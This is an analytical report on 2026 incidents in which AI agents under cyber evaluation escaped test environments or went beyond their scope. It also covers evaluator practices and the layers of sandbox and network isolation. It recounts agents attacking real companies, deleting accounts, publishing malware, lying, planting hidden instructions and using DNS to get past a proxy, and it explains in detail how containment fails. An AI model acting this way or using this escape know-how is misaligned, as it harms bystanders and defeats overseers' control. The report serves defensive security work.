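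That is fair about capability but less convincing about behaviour, because being able to break into a site doesn't explain a decision to do so. Anthropic replayed the similar Opus 4.7 incident with other models, starting from the point where Opus 4.7 found the real company. Opus 4.7 held back in about 17% of replays, Opus 5 in just under half and Mythos 5.1 in about 82%. The choice of model made a large difference, although none held back every time. Irregular also has an interest in the question because it built the test. If models from several vendors made the same mistake, that reflects badly on models in general as well as on the test.

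An accidentally open connection doesn't explain AISI's incident, because AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* reports that a Claude Mythos model used fake accounts to press a developer to accept malicious code, then lied about it. Semafor notes that the agents were being tested on their hacking ability, so the testers had asked them to hack. But the developer was a bystander, and AISI called the activity "unsanctioned".

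The harm in Anthropic's incidents required both a connection through which the model could reach third parties and a model reckless enough to harm them. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Irregular thinks that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents for now, but perhaps not once models are stronger. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) go further and say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

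### Assuming that the model will try

When writing its threat model, a vendor is safest assuming that the restraint of the model under test provides no protection. The vendor can make that assumption without settling the question of cause.

Even a fairly well-behaved model can be likely to go out of bounds at least once in a large test campaign. Suppose a vendor runs one agent on each of ExploitGym's 198 unsolved tasks, and the runs are independent. At a hypothetical 3% chance of each agent going out of bounds, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.97^198, or 99.8%. At a hypothetical 1%, it is still about 86%. An attack tree for the campaign should therefore assign a probability of 1 to the step "an agent tries to get out".

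If a vendor relied on the model's restraint and wanted to keep the chance of any attempt below 1% over 10,000 runs, the model could make an attempt in only about one in a million runs. To be 95% confident of that rate, the vendor would need about three million test runs without an attempt, in conditions that the model couldn't tell apart from the real ones. The vendor would have to repeat these tests after any change to the model or its instructions.

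Restraint is still worth improving. If fewer agents try to get out, fewer will come across a flaw in the sandbox, and the people watching will have fewer alarms to investigate. Solvable tasks, clear limits and a working way to stop also take little effort to provide, but it would be a mistake to count any of them as a barrier.

The vendor can add the model to its list of possible attackers, with all the tools and information the test gives it, and check whether each defence would still work if the model ignored every instruction. A firewall rule might still work if the model can't change it, but the vendor couldn't rely on a prompt telling the model to stay off the internet, its refusal training, or a good score in an earlier simulation.

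## Outside evaluators that serve several vendors

A vendor that assumes its model will try to escape depends on the sandbox to contain it, and another company may have built that sandbox. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in test environments built by Irregular, the evaluator specialising in hacking tests. Irregular was also testing OpenAI's models, and at least one of those models attacked a real website in the same way.

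### Why vendors hire evaluators, and what access they give

Vendors want both expertise and credibility from an outside evaluator. Anthropic says its partners offer more varied environments than it could build alone and an independent assessment of its models. Hurel and colleagues add that commercial pressure can leave a vendor with blind spots in its own testing. Regulation also encourages outside evaluation. Vendors that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including versions without safeguards where appropriate. The code doesn't define "sufficient", so each vendor has to agree on a definition with its evaluator.

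Hurel and colleagues take their three levels of access from other researchers, who call them black-box, grey-box and white-box. An evaluator with black-box access can only ask the model questions and read its answers, and gets only basic documentation. Grey-box access can include fine-tuning and a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the vendor's own test results.

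An evaluator running black-box tests can try only so many inputs. It may also mistake the cause of a behaviour because it can't see how the model works.

An evaluator can still run a hacking test with this level of access, because the test needs only a connection to the model, some tools and a target. The danger to bystanders depends on what the model can reach, so how deeply an evaluator can see into the model is a poor guide to that danger.

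Several vendors often share an evaluator. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first report on frontier risks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In an outline of its security, METR (2026) lists strong network isolation, narrow permissions and information barriers around sensitive material. These measures suit an evaluator whose main worry is leaking a vendor's secrets, but an evaluator that runs hacking tests also has to protect people outside the test.

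### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

The framework Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026 is mainly about vendors' secrets. The table lists its seven categories of risk. The last column, on who would usually suffer first, is an interpretation.

| Category | What happens | Who suffers first |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | Vendor |
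| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the vendor's methods to build a similar model | Vendor |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for instance by corrupting its training data | Vendor and customers |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards | Customers or the targets of misuse |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive information about the model leaks by mistake | Vendor |
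| Credential compromise | Someone steals and uses an evaluator's login | Vendor |
| Access persistence | An evaluator's access outlasts the agreed period and someone exploits it | Vendor |

Hurel and colleagues add weaponisation, the use of a model to cause harm in the world, as a possible outcome of these risks.

Their matrix rates how much each type of access an evaluator might have contributes to each risk. They count six types of access in their summary and seven in the text, but the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation results. The other six rows are questions and answers, reading the model's internals, changing them, configuration, the environment and tools around the model, and the computers it runs on. A cell is rated "high" if that type of access is a main mechanism for the threat, "medium" if it makes the threat meaningfully worse, and "low" if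 it contributes only indirectly.

One of the "high" cells is where the environment and tools meet access persistence, because an intruder could hide a backdoor in a tool connected to the model. If an evaluator's agent uses a tool that holds a login for the vendor's systems, and nobody cancels that login when the contract ends, the intruder can keep coming back through the tool. Hurel and colleagues recommend that the vendor make such logins expire automatically. They also want both parties to review access regularly, look for dormant accounts and write an end date into the contract.

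The same row shows how little the matrix covers bystanders. The environment and tools include network access, which let Anthropic's models reach real companies. Yet Hurel and colleagues rate only two of the row's eight cells, fewer than in any other row, and mark accidental exposure as not applicable. Even a rating there would not have covered attacks by the model, because that category is for leaks of information about it.

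Hurel and colleagues recognise that a model may misbehave on its own, but they chose to consider only human actions. That was a reasonable limit for a study of how to share access safely. A vendor that wanted to use the matrix for hacking tests could add a column for harm to outsiders. Network access would rate "high" in that column by the study's definition, since an agent can hardly attack an outsider without it.

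The framework's division of responsibility also fits these tests poorly. Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control to the vendor and most procedures and contract terms to both parties, but nothing to the evaluator alone. This works when the test runs on the vendor's systems, but in Anthropic's incidents the evaluator had built the environment and was better placed than the vendor to know how the environment's network was set up.

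### What happened in Irregular's environments

In all four incidents, Anthropic wrongly told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, and did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

The models got online in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7's container had a direct connection. Claude Mythos 5 found credentials inside its task that gave it access. An internal research model ran on a machine that was not supposed to reach the internet, but its target machines could, so it went through them. OpenAI's incident involved similar transitive paths.

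Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions to attack the intended target, without success. It then searched more widely and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded the email addresses of all the real company's users, collected chat histories and deleted a user's account. In its July account of the incident, Anthropic had mentioned stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data, but not the deletion.

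Opus 4.7 continued the attack even though it had identified the company as real. When Anthropic later questioned the model at points during the attack, it answered in 75% of samples that it had permission. When asked who had given it permission, it answered every time that it had none. It almost never raised this question unprompted.

Mythos 5 found instructions for a fictional company's new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and wait for the company to install it. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution, presumably with a simulated registry.

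The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and most email providers wanted a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use credentials for payment services to buy a number. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It published the package more than 1,300 actions after choosing its plan, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely test new packages. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's live database.

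Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that publishing to the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay". It dismissed this concern partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. When the scanners started installing its package, it concluded that they were scripted characters in the exercise.

The evaluation environment shut down the internal research model's target machine after 24 hours, partway through the evaluation. The model tested whether the internet it could see was real and concluded that this internet was a sealed replica. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets and took some nearby systems for machines set up for other contestants. It used passwords and access tokens to break into one company's systems, downloaded files and installed a script for controlling a machine remotely.

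The research model eventually recognised a real company's name, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. In July, Anthropic found it encouraging that its most recent model had been the one to stop. In later replays, however, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop looks more like luck. When replays allowed it to quit, through a working command for abandoning a broken task, it always gave up within four turns of finding that its target had gone.

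In the January run, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own task by giving the target a network address that another machine was using. Unable to quit, it found a password file on an outsider's machine, became an administrator there and read one person's private information. It got out by the same route as the research model, whose recorded reasoning mentions June 2026, so the route seems to have stayed open for about five months.

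### How one supplier's error reached several vendors

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) describes the same combination of faults. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the environment was online by mistake, and a fictional target shared its name with a real domain. A model broke into the real site, then found and used credentials for it.

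Only this part of OpenAI's disclosure shares a cause with Anthropic's incidents. The same announcement covers an incident at AISI, which had deliberately enabled internet access. AISI no longer does so by default, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in had a different cause, because OpenAI's agents had to exploit software flaws to get out.

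The Next Web summed up the cases involving Irregular as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". The third lab appears to be Meta, whose case is much less well documented. The main evidence that Meta's case had the same cause is Irregular's general statement that all later disclosures by its customers refer to the issue Anthropic reported on 30 July.

Irregular also says that this issue came from a single evaluation scenario. That fits the name clash, which affected several customers, but not everything Anthropic found. Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario, and the models did not all get out the same way.

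If an evaluator uses the same scenario for several vendors, any mistake in it carries over to each vendor's tests, and each new model gets another chance to find the same hole. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, with at least the new model and an older one for comparison. Reuse also increases the risk to bystanders. The company with the unlucky name had to deal with models from several vendors, and Opus 4.7 found user accounts there that other AI agents had probably created.

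Sharing an evaluator makes it more likely that all the vendors have a problem in the same year, but less likely that any of them does. Suppose each of three evaluators has an independent 5% chance of a dangerous fault in a given year, and any such fault affects all its customers. If three vendors each use a different evaluator, the chance that at least one vendor has a problem that year is about 14%, and the chance that all three do is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If they share one evaluator, both chances are 5%.

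A shared evaluator can also spread warnings faster. OpenAI heard from Irregular within two days of Anthropic's call, whereas a vendor with a separate evaluator might have learned nothing useful from that call. But someone has to find the fault first, and nobody had found this one for months.

### Who should have checked the isolation

Anthropic attributes the open connection to both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which suggests that the companies had different ideas of how the environment should work, and a "misconfiguration", which suggests that someone set it up wrongly. Irregular says that access was unintentional and that it wants a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up. Neither company says whose job it was to test the connection before a run.

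Irregular could have checked for internet access by trying to reach a public website from every machine in the environment, including the targets. Anthropic could have done the same before telling its models that they were offline.

Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. That is a sensible rule for a vendor, because the vendor decides to switch the safeguards off and usually knows most about what its model can do. In its August account of its security work, Anthropic admits that a hardening effort begun in April had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It had mostly checked only a sample of transcripts after the tests ended.

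SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that these contracts usually cover the engagement but not the evaluator's underlying infrastructure. A contract can list the permitted targets correctly while the test environment is connected to the wrong network. The commentary proposes that each evaluation leave a "receipt" so that a buyer could find out months later whether its tests had used a faulty configuration.

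Anthropic's search shows why such a record would help. Its first review missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts, which contained the January incident, in August while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. Once Anthropic had found one open route, a record of each run's network settings would have let it look up the other runs that had the same route, though the record would not have revealed a fault that nobody knew about.

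### Anthropic's requirements for partners

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the four incidents. It resumed them with a set of practices, published on 31 August, for every organisation that tests these models with reduced safeguards. The table compares the practices with what went wrong in each incident.

| Practice | Likely effect on the four incidents |
|---|---|
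| No internet access by default, with a connection only to the model's own interface | Would have prevented all four, if it worked as intended |
| Verify this configuration before every evaluation | Should have revealed at least the direct connection |
| Have the model look for ways out beforehand | Might have revealed the others, since Mythos 5 was online by its 30th action |
| Confirm that the task has a solution | Could have missed two, because their targets became unreachable during the run |
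| State targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt, as instructions | Might have stopped Opus 4.7, which assumed it had permission |
| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of scope | Could have cut all four short |

Before a test, the model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise this search closely, the sandbox has no internet connection, and ideally it sits inside a second sandbox. Anthropic wants partners to search at length because a test may run thousands of times, and one of those runs could find a way out that a brief search missed.

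A target can fail partway through a run, so the solvability check needs to continue during the run. A partner could check regularly that the target still responds and end the run if it doesn't.

Anthropic's list has no rule about fictional names. Irregular plans to recheck names before each run, because people keep registering new domains. It would be more reliable to register the fictional company's domain before using it, or to use an ending such as ".test", which internet naming rules reserve so that no public site can have it. However, a ".test" ending would make the exercise less realistic, and neither method would stop a model from attacking a company with a similar name.

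The practices also leave room for exceptions when a test needs internet access. In those cases, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. Anthropic has promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its suppliers, but the practices don't specify how it will verify that a partner follows them. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that in October, NIST and two other US agencies recommended external auditors and strict lists of permitted network connections as voluntary practices.

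Other vendors' tests would benefit if Irregular applied Anthropic's rules to all its environments, but the rules don't require this. OpenAI said in August that it would review its own arrangements with outside testers, including isolation, monitoring and when to stop a test.

### Irregular's defence

Irregular says that evaluators sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. The scenario whose fictional name matched a real domain was meant to test whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company steal data from a production database. The model had to explore the company's network, find private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular had checked the name against existing companies and websites but missed the domain because it was obscure.

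The need for realism may justify some online tests, but it doesn't explain these incidents, because Anthropic and OpenAI both say the environments were supposed to be offline. An evaluator can't defend an internet connection by citing its benefits if neither the evaluator nor its customer knew the connection existed.

Irregular's point about time is stronger. It usually has about 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the longest would have taken about 50% to 70% of that time. That leaves little time to read logs or repeat a test, especially if the trouble starts late in a run. But a basic connection test takes minutes, so a tight deadline is a poor reason to skip it. Vendors could also allow more time before a release.

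Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, told The Record that Irregular's account was "full of excuses". Irregular is greatly expanding its manual review of logs, even though it says manual review is insufficient for their volume. The Record pointed this out as a possible contradiction, but the two positions are compatible because Irregular says it still needs manual review as well as better automated tools.

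Irregular also says it has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data. That statement covers the vendors that pay for its tests, but not the companies whose systems the models entered, because they were not its customers.

Irregular promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, including when to allow internet access, and OpenAI said it would take part. Irregular does not appear to have published the paper as of early December 2026.

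### METR's investigation

Anthropic said in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic and METR can extend the agreement beyond its initial eight weeks.

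These terms are broader than those for some of METR's other work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the three METR researchers expect different terms in future.

As of early December, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents. Its 5 November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its research is a separate project, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out. Anthropic describes METR's access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff but does not mention access to Irregular's. METR may therefore be able to say more about why the models attacked real companies than about how Irregular's environments came to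 be online.

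## Network isolation of test environments

Isolating a test means keeping the agent's programs off the machine that runs the sandbox and limiting which other machines those programs can contact. In Irregular's environments, the network did not block the models, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package server reachable from inside the sandbox. A test needs both protections, because an agent can exploit overly permissive network connections even from a strong sandbox, and can get around strict network rules if it takes over the machine that enforces them.

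### Five layers of isolation

The table lists the layers roughly from weakest to strongest. Vendors can combine them, for instance by running a container inside a micro virtual machine on a separate network. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and hardware.

| Layer | What it separates | What is still shared | What must fail for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The agent's files and programs from others on the machine | The host's kernel | The container's settings, or the kernel |
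| Micro virtual machine | The agent's own kernel from the host's | The hardware and the program that runs the virtual machines | That program, or the part of the host's kernel that supports it |
| Separate host | The test from other work on the same hardware | The network and the systems that manage the machines | A network control, or an administrator's login |
| Separate network | The test from the vendor's other systems and the internet | Gateways, firewalls and any service that both sides can reach | A firewall rule, or one of those services |
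| Physical disconnection | The test from every outside network | People, and the files they carry in and out | Someone's care with those files, or a stray cable or wireless link |

Containers start quickly and cost little, but their shared kernel is a weak point. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that the tool gVisor reduces this exposure by handling a container's requests in a substitute kernel, with some loss of speed.

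A micro virtual machine, or microVM, gives the agent its own kernel and only a few simulated devices. *SideKernel* (2026) explains that an agent would have to escape the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. Amazon's cloud uses a microVM system called Firecracker to run untrusted code.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compared how much a program inside each kind of sandbox could learn about the host. An ordinary container revealed 10 details and gVisor revealed two, including how much memory the host had. Of three microVM products, two revealed nothing and one revealed the processor model. Such details could help an agent choose an attack that suits the host, though they don't themselves let it escape.

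MicroVMs on the same host still share a processor. In OpenAI's tests in the autumn, agents in separate microVMs exchanged secrets by changing the contents of the processor's cache and timing how long reads took. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* notes that this needs two cooperating agents, and that in most of its tests of such channels OpenAI had pointed the agents to the channel or given them a protocol. The channel threatens the separation between agents more than it threatens customers, unless a vendor runs tests and products on the same machines. Putting the microVMs on separate hosts removes the channel.

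Physical disconnection, or air-gapping, is the most expensive layer. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said air-gapping AI data centres would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and that he doubted the added security would justify the cost. A single hacking test needs far fewer machines than a training run, but it still needs hardware that can run the model. An outside evaluator that uses the model over the internet can't disconnect unless the vendor hands over the weights, which could then be stolen.

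### How often models break out

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, measured how well models escape from containers with known weaknesses. They built 18 tasks, with weaknesses ranging from careless settings to kernel flaws. They ran each container inside a virtual machine, to confine any model that escaped the container, and hid a flag on the virtual machine. Each model made five attempts at each task.

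There is less evidence on virtual machines. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) counted only six papers on escapes and adversarial testing, and at least one of those instead measures whether agents will run code already known to be dangerous. The most informative result comes from an experiment described in Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026). An engineer asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer, then improved the defences and asked again.

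| Configuration | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Container with a known weakness, 2.5 million tokens per attempt | GPT-5 | Escaped in 50% of attempts |
| Same | Claude Opus 4.5 | Escaped in 49% |
| Same | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Escaped in 18% |
| Container with a known weakness, 100 million tokens per attempt | Claude Mythos Preview | Escaped at least once in all 18 tasks |
| Ordinary virtual machine, supporting software from an older Linux release | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Escaped |
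| Ordinary virtual machine, its software rebuilt from the latest source | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Escaped |
| Firecracker microVM | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Crashed the host but did not escape |

The container figures come from containers with a planted weakness and nobody watching, so they don't show how often a model would escape a well-maintained one. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 did well on tasks that an expert could finish in half an hour, succeeded in 40% of attempts at medium-difficulty tasks and never solved the hardest ones. Mythos Preview solved the hardest tasks too, but part of the improvement may come from its token budget, which was 40 times as large (a token is a short piece of text). The sandbox crashed in all 14 of its failed attempts. In a real test, a crash would end the attempt and probably attract attention.

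Models also found four ways out that Marchand and colleagues had not intended. Two used default passwords on the surrounding virtual machine, so even specialists building a test of escapes had left a gap in the outer layer.

A well-maintained container may not stay secure for long. In October, OpenAI had an upcoming model search the latest Linux kernel for flaws. The model produced working attacks on 948 flaws, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of $1,279, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). When OpenAI finished its analysis ten days later, the kernel's maintainers had fixed 61 of the flaws. OpenAI tested the attacks on a desktop system, and containers usually block some of the requests that such attacks need. But if just 1% of the attacks on the 887 unfixed flaws worked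 from inside a container, an agent would have about nine ways out of a fully updated one.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. The Trail of Bits experiment suggests that an ordinary virtual machine may no longer be enough. GPT-5.6-Cyber's first attempt only crashed the host, though Trail of Bits counts it as an escape. The next attempt used flaws that developers had already fixed, but the host had not received the updates. The last attempt took roughly 12 hours and combined three previously unknown flaws with a fourth that the host's Linux distribution had not yet patched.

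The experiment ran on one person's computer with some hardware protections switched off, so it can't establish an escape rate. The model did not escape from Firecracker, which is encouraging, but Trail of Bits thinks it might have with more time. TechCentral.ie reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's own agents later escaped from microVMs by chaining several flaws. A vendor should therefore plan for an agent that controls the host and determine what the network would still block.

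### Controlling outgoing traffic

Under default-deny egress, the network blocks all outgoing traffic except what a rule allows. If an engineer forgets to add a rule, something in the test stops working and somebody notices. If the network allows traffic by default, a forgotten block rule leaves a way out without causing any visible failure.

The exceptions make up an allowlist. Many allowlists name only the permitted sites, which is too coarse for a site like GitHub, where people both download code and submit changes to other people's projects. *Sandlock* (2026) argues for rules that also cover the type of request and the exact path on the site. Such a rule could allow an agent's request to download one tool and block all its other requests. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to apply the rule. Even a request to read a page can carry information out in the requested address.

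Name lookups need a separate control. Before a program can contact a site by name, it gets the site's numerical address from a resolver, using the Domain Name System (DNS). A resolver that doesn't have the address normally queries other servers on the internet. That query leaves the test environment even if the firewall blocks every connection to the site, and the reply brings data back in. The resolver for a test should answer only for a fixed list of internal names and never forward queries.

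A package mirror is a local copy of a public software registry. It should be read-only, so that agents can fetch packages but not add or change them. Many mirrors are caches, which download a package the first time someone requests it. A cache needs its own internet connection, and each request for a new package changes its contents, so another agent may be able to detect the request. OpenAI's testing agents later passed information through a cache of security certificates in the company's offline copy of the web. A mirror with a fixed set of files and no outside connection avoids both problems.

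These rules don't help if the agent can edit them. An agent with full control of a virtual machine can switch off any firewall running inside it. OpenAI's outbound controls stopped such an agent in July because they ran outside the virtual machine, but agents in a later run used stolen cloud credentials to create new public entry points. The rules, and the credentials needed to change them, therefore have to be out of the agent's reach.

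Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, propose giving each agent's virtual machine a partner that handles all its network and storage traffic. The processor isolates the two from each other, so taking over one should not give control of the other. File access and small network messages lost less than 15% of their performance, but network bandwidth fell by half or more. Abdollahi and colleagues expect the lost bandwidth to matter little for typical agent tasks, and it seems acceptable for a hacking test, which moves little data.

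### One package request in a sound design

Suppose an agent in a hacking test needs a Python library for taking compiled programs apart. In a sound design, the request would go through these steps:

1. The agent runs the usual installation command inside a microVM. The microVM has one channel out, to a proxy on the host, and contains no real passwords. *Tracekit Box* describes a system like this, in which the agent holds a placeholder and the proxy substitutes the real password only for the exact sites that need it.
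2. The installer looks up the mirror's name. The resolver finds it on its fixed list and returns an internal address.
3. The proxy checks that the request is a download and that the path belongs to an approved package. It records the request in a log that the agent can't change.
4. A firewall on the wider network, with different administrators and passwords, separately checks that the traffic is going to the mirror.
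5. The mirror sends the file. If it doesn't have the file, it returns an error and does not look elsewhere.
6. If the task really needs a missing library, a member of staff requests it. A machine that no agent can contact downloads the library, checks it and adds it to the next version of the mirror.

An agent that took over this mirror would control a machine with no secrets and no internet connection, and would still have to get past the firewall. At OpenAI, by contrast, taking over the package server gave an agent internet access.

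The design still has weak points. Every request passes through the proxy, so a flaw in it would be valuable to an agent, and the downloading machine could bring in a malicious package. The connection to the model also needs care. Marchand and colleagues run the software that calls the model outside the sandbox and send commands in, so the sandbox does not need to contact the model. The main drawback for researchers is delay, since a missing library may take hours to arrive.

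### OpenAI's rebuilt environment

On 20 July, while tracing the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, OpenAI began requiring microVMs for all work in the affected research environment. At first it blocked all outgoing traffic from that work, and it later removed Artifactory. It also paused some training for two weeks during the summer while it strengthened the environment.

OpenAI's design, described in August, requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Two independent sets of network controls surround that code, one at the sandbox level and one at the cluster level. High-risk work may not reach the internet, either directly or through another service, and can use only a store of saved web pages where a task needs it. Other research can fetch live pages through the same service if OpenAI approves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of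 cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that compromising one workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the internet anyway. Its task, which had nothing to do with hacking, was to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues, using the saved pages. When its searches failed, the agent guessed that the question came from a public test called BrowseComp, found that test's data among the saved pages and looked for the answer there. It then tried to contact a public chatbot. The proxy blocked the request, but the environment's DNS resolver could reach the internet, and the agent used the resolver to pass questions to the chatbot.

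Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent first asked for the capital of France. Once it had an answer, it sent 18 more questions, of which 14 contained clues from the task and four asked for ways to reach the web.

The harm seems to have been slight, but the failure was basic, because the agent needed only a misconfigured resolver, not an unknown software flaw. OpenAI said its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Two independent layers should have caught a single mistake, so at least one evidently did not cover name lookups. OpenAI afterwards added blocking at two layers and limited web requests to approved sites, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

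OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also had teams of its strongest models attack the environment and try to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. Some tests assumed that an agent had already left its sandbox, evaded the monitors and taken over the host.

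These agents found previously unknown flaws and ways to escape from virtual machines. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that were difficult to exploit or that the monitors would have caught. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and that almost every one of those services had flaws that the agents found and that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI says it has since patched the software and tightened the network rules.

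On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it would train frontier models without live internet access. The rule applies until better safeguards "justify broader internet access" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) repeated the rule and described three layers of containment: sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines around the sandboxes, and perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

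However, the cluster is still physically connected to outside networks. OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing need outside connections. The services that help staff watch the agents are therefore also among the most likely ways for the agents to get out. A vendor could reduce this risk by sending logs over a one-way hardware link, which lets data out but not in. Authentication couldn't use such a link because it needs replies.

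OpenAI's rule covers its own frontier training, but not every test run by outside evaluators. According to TechCentral.ie, Anthropic has also disabled live web access for its internal evaluations and now expects outside testers to work offline by default.

### AISI's deliberate internet access

In AISI's July incident, agents took unsanctioned actions without escaping from their sandboxes. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems, but the agents had open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. No agent tried to escape, so the incident provides little evidence of how strong the sandboxes were.

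Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models stayed in bounds in all 44 of their runs. These rates are not a reliable guide to future tests, because most of the actions belonged to one line of activity and the runs influenced each other. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

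Besides pressing a volunteer developer to accept malicious code, Mythos 5 used a transfer service to send people files, aiming to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful programs. It also planted hidden instructions where it thought other AI systems might follow them. GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub login that another vendor's agent had exposed, and put a server containing attack code on the public internet, though the set-up didn't work. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases avoiding harm depended on people being careful.

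AISI had authorised attacks only on the simulated networks. The prompt listed those networks as well as several systems that were out of bounds, but, as OpenAI notes, it didn't say how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

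Downloading tools doesn't require opening accounts, submitting code or sending messages to strangers. An allowlist that permitted only downloads from a few sites would have met AISI's stated need and blocked the most serious actions. It would also have blocked Tor, the anonymity network that one agent used to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its evaluations except its hacking tests, where an agent could do the most damage. It is now adding these controls to its cyber ranges.

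### What a test loses without the internet

AISI shares Irregular's view that an offline test may understate what a model can do. A real attacker can look up documentation, download tools, rent servers and write to people. Safeguards based on a score that is too low may be too weak, which would put customers and everyone else at risk after release.

The size of this effect is uncertain, and AISI's public account of its incident gives no figure. In CyberBinGym, Codex found most of the flaws with access to little more than software registries, which suggests that at least some difficult hacking needs no wider access. OpenAI says the live internet is unnecessary for "most evaluation" but does not name the exceptions. An evaluator could roughly and safely estimate the effect by running the same range with and without a large collection of saved tools and documents. If the collection barely changed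 the score, live access might not add much either.

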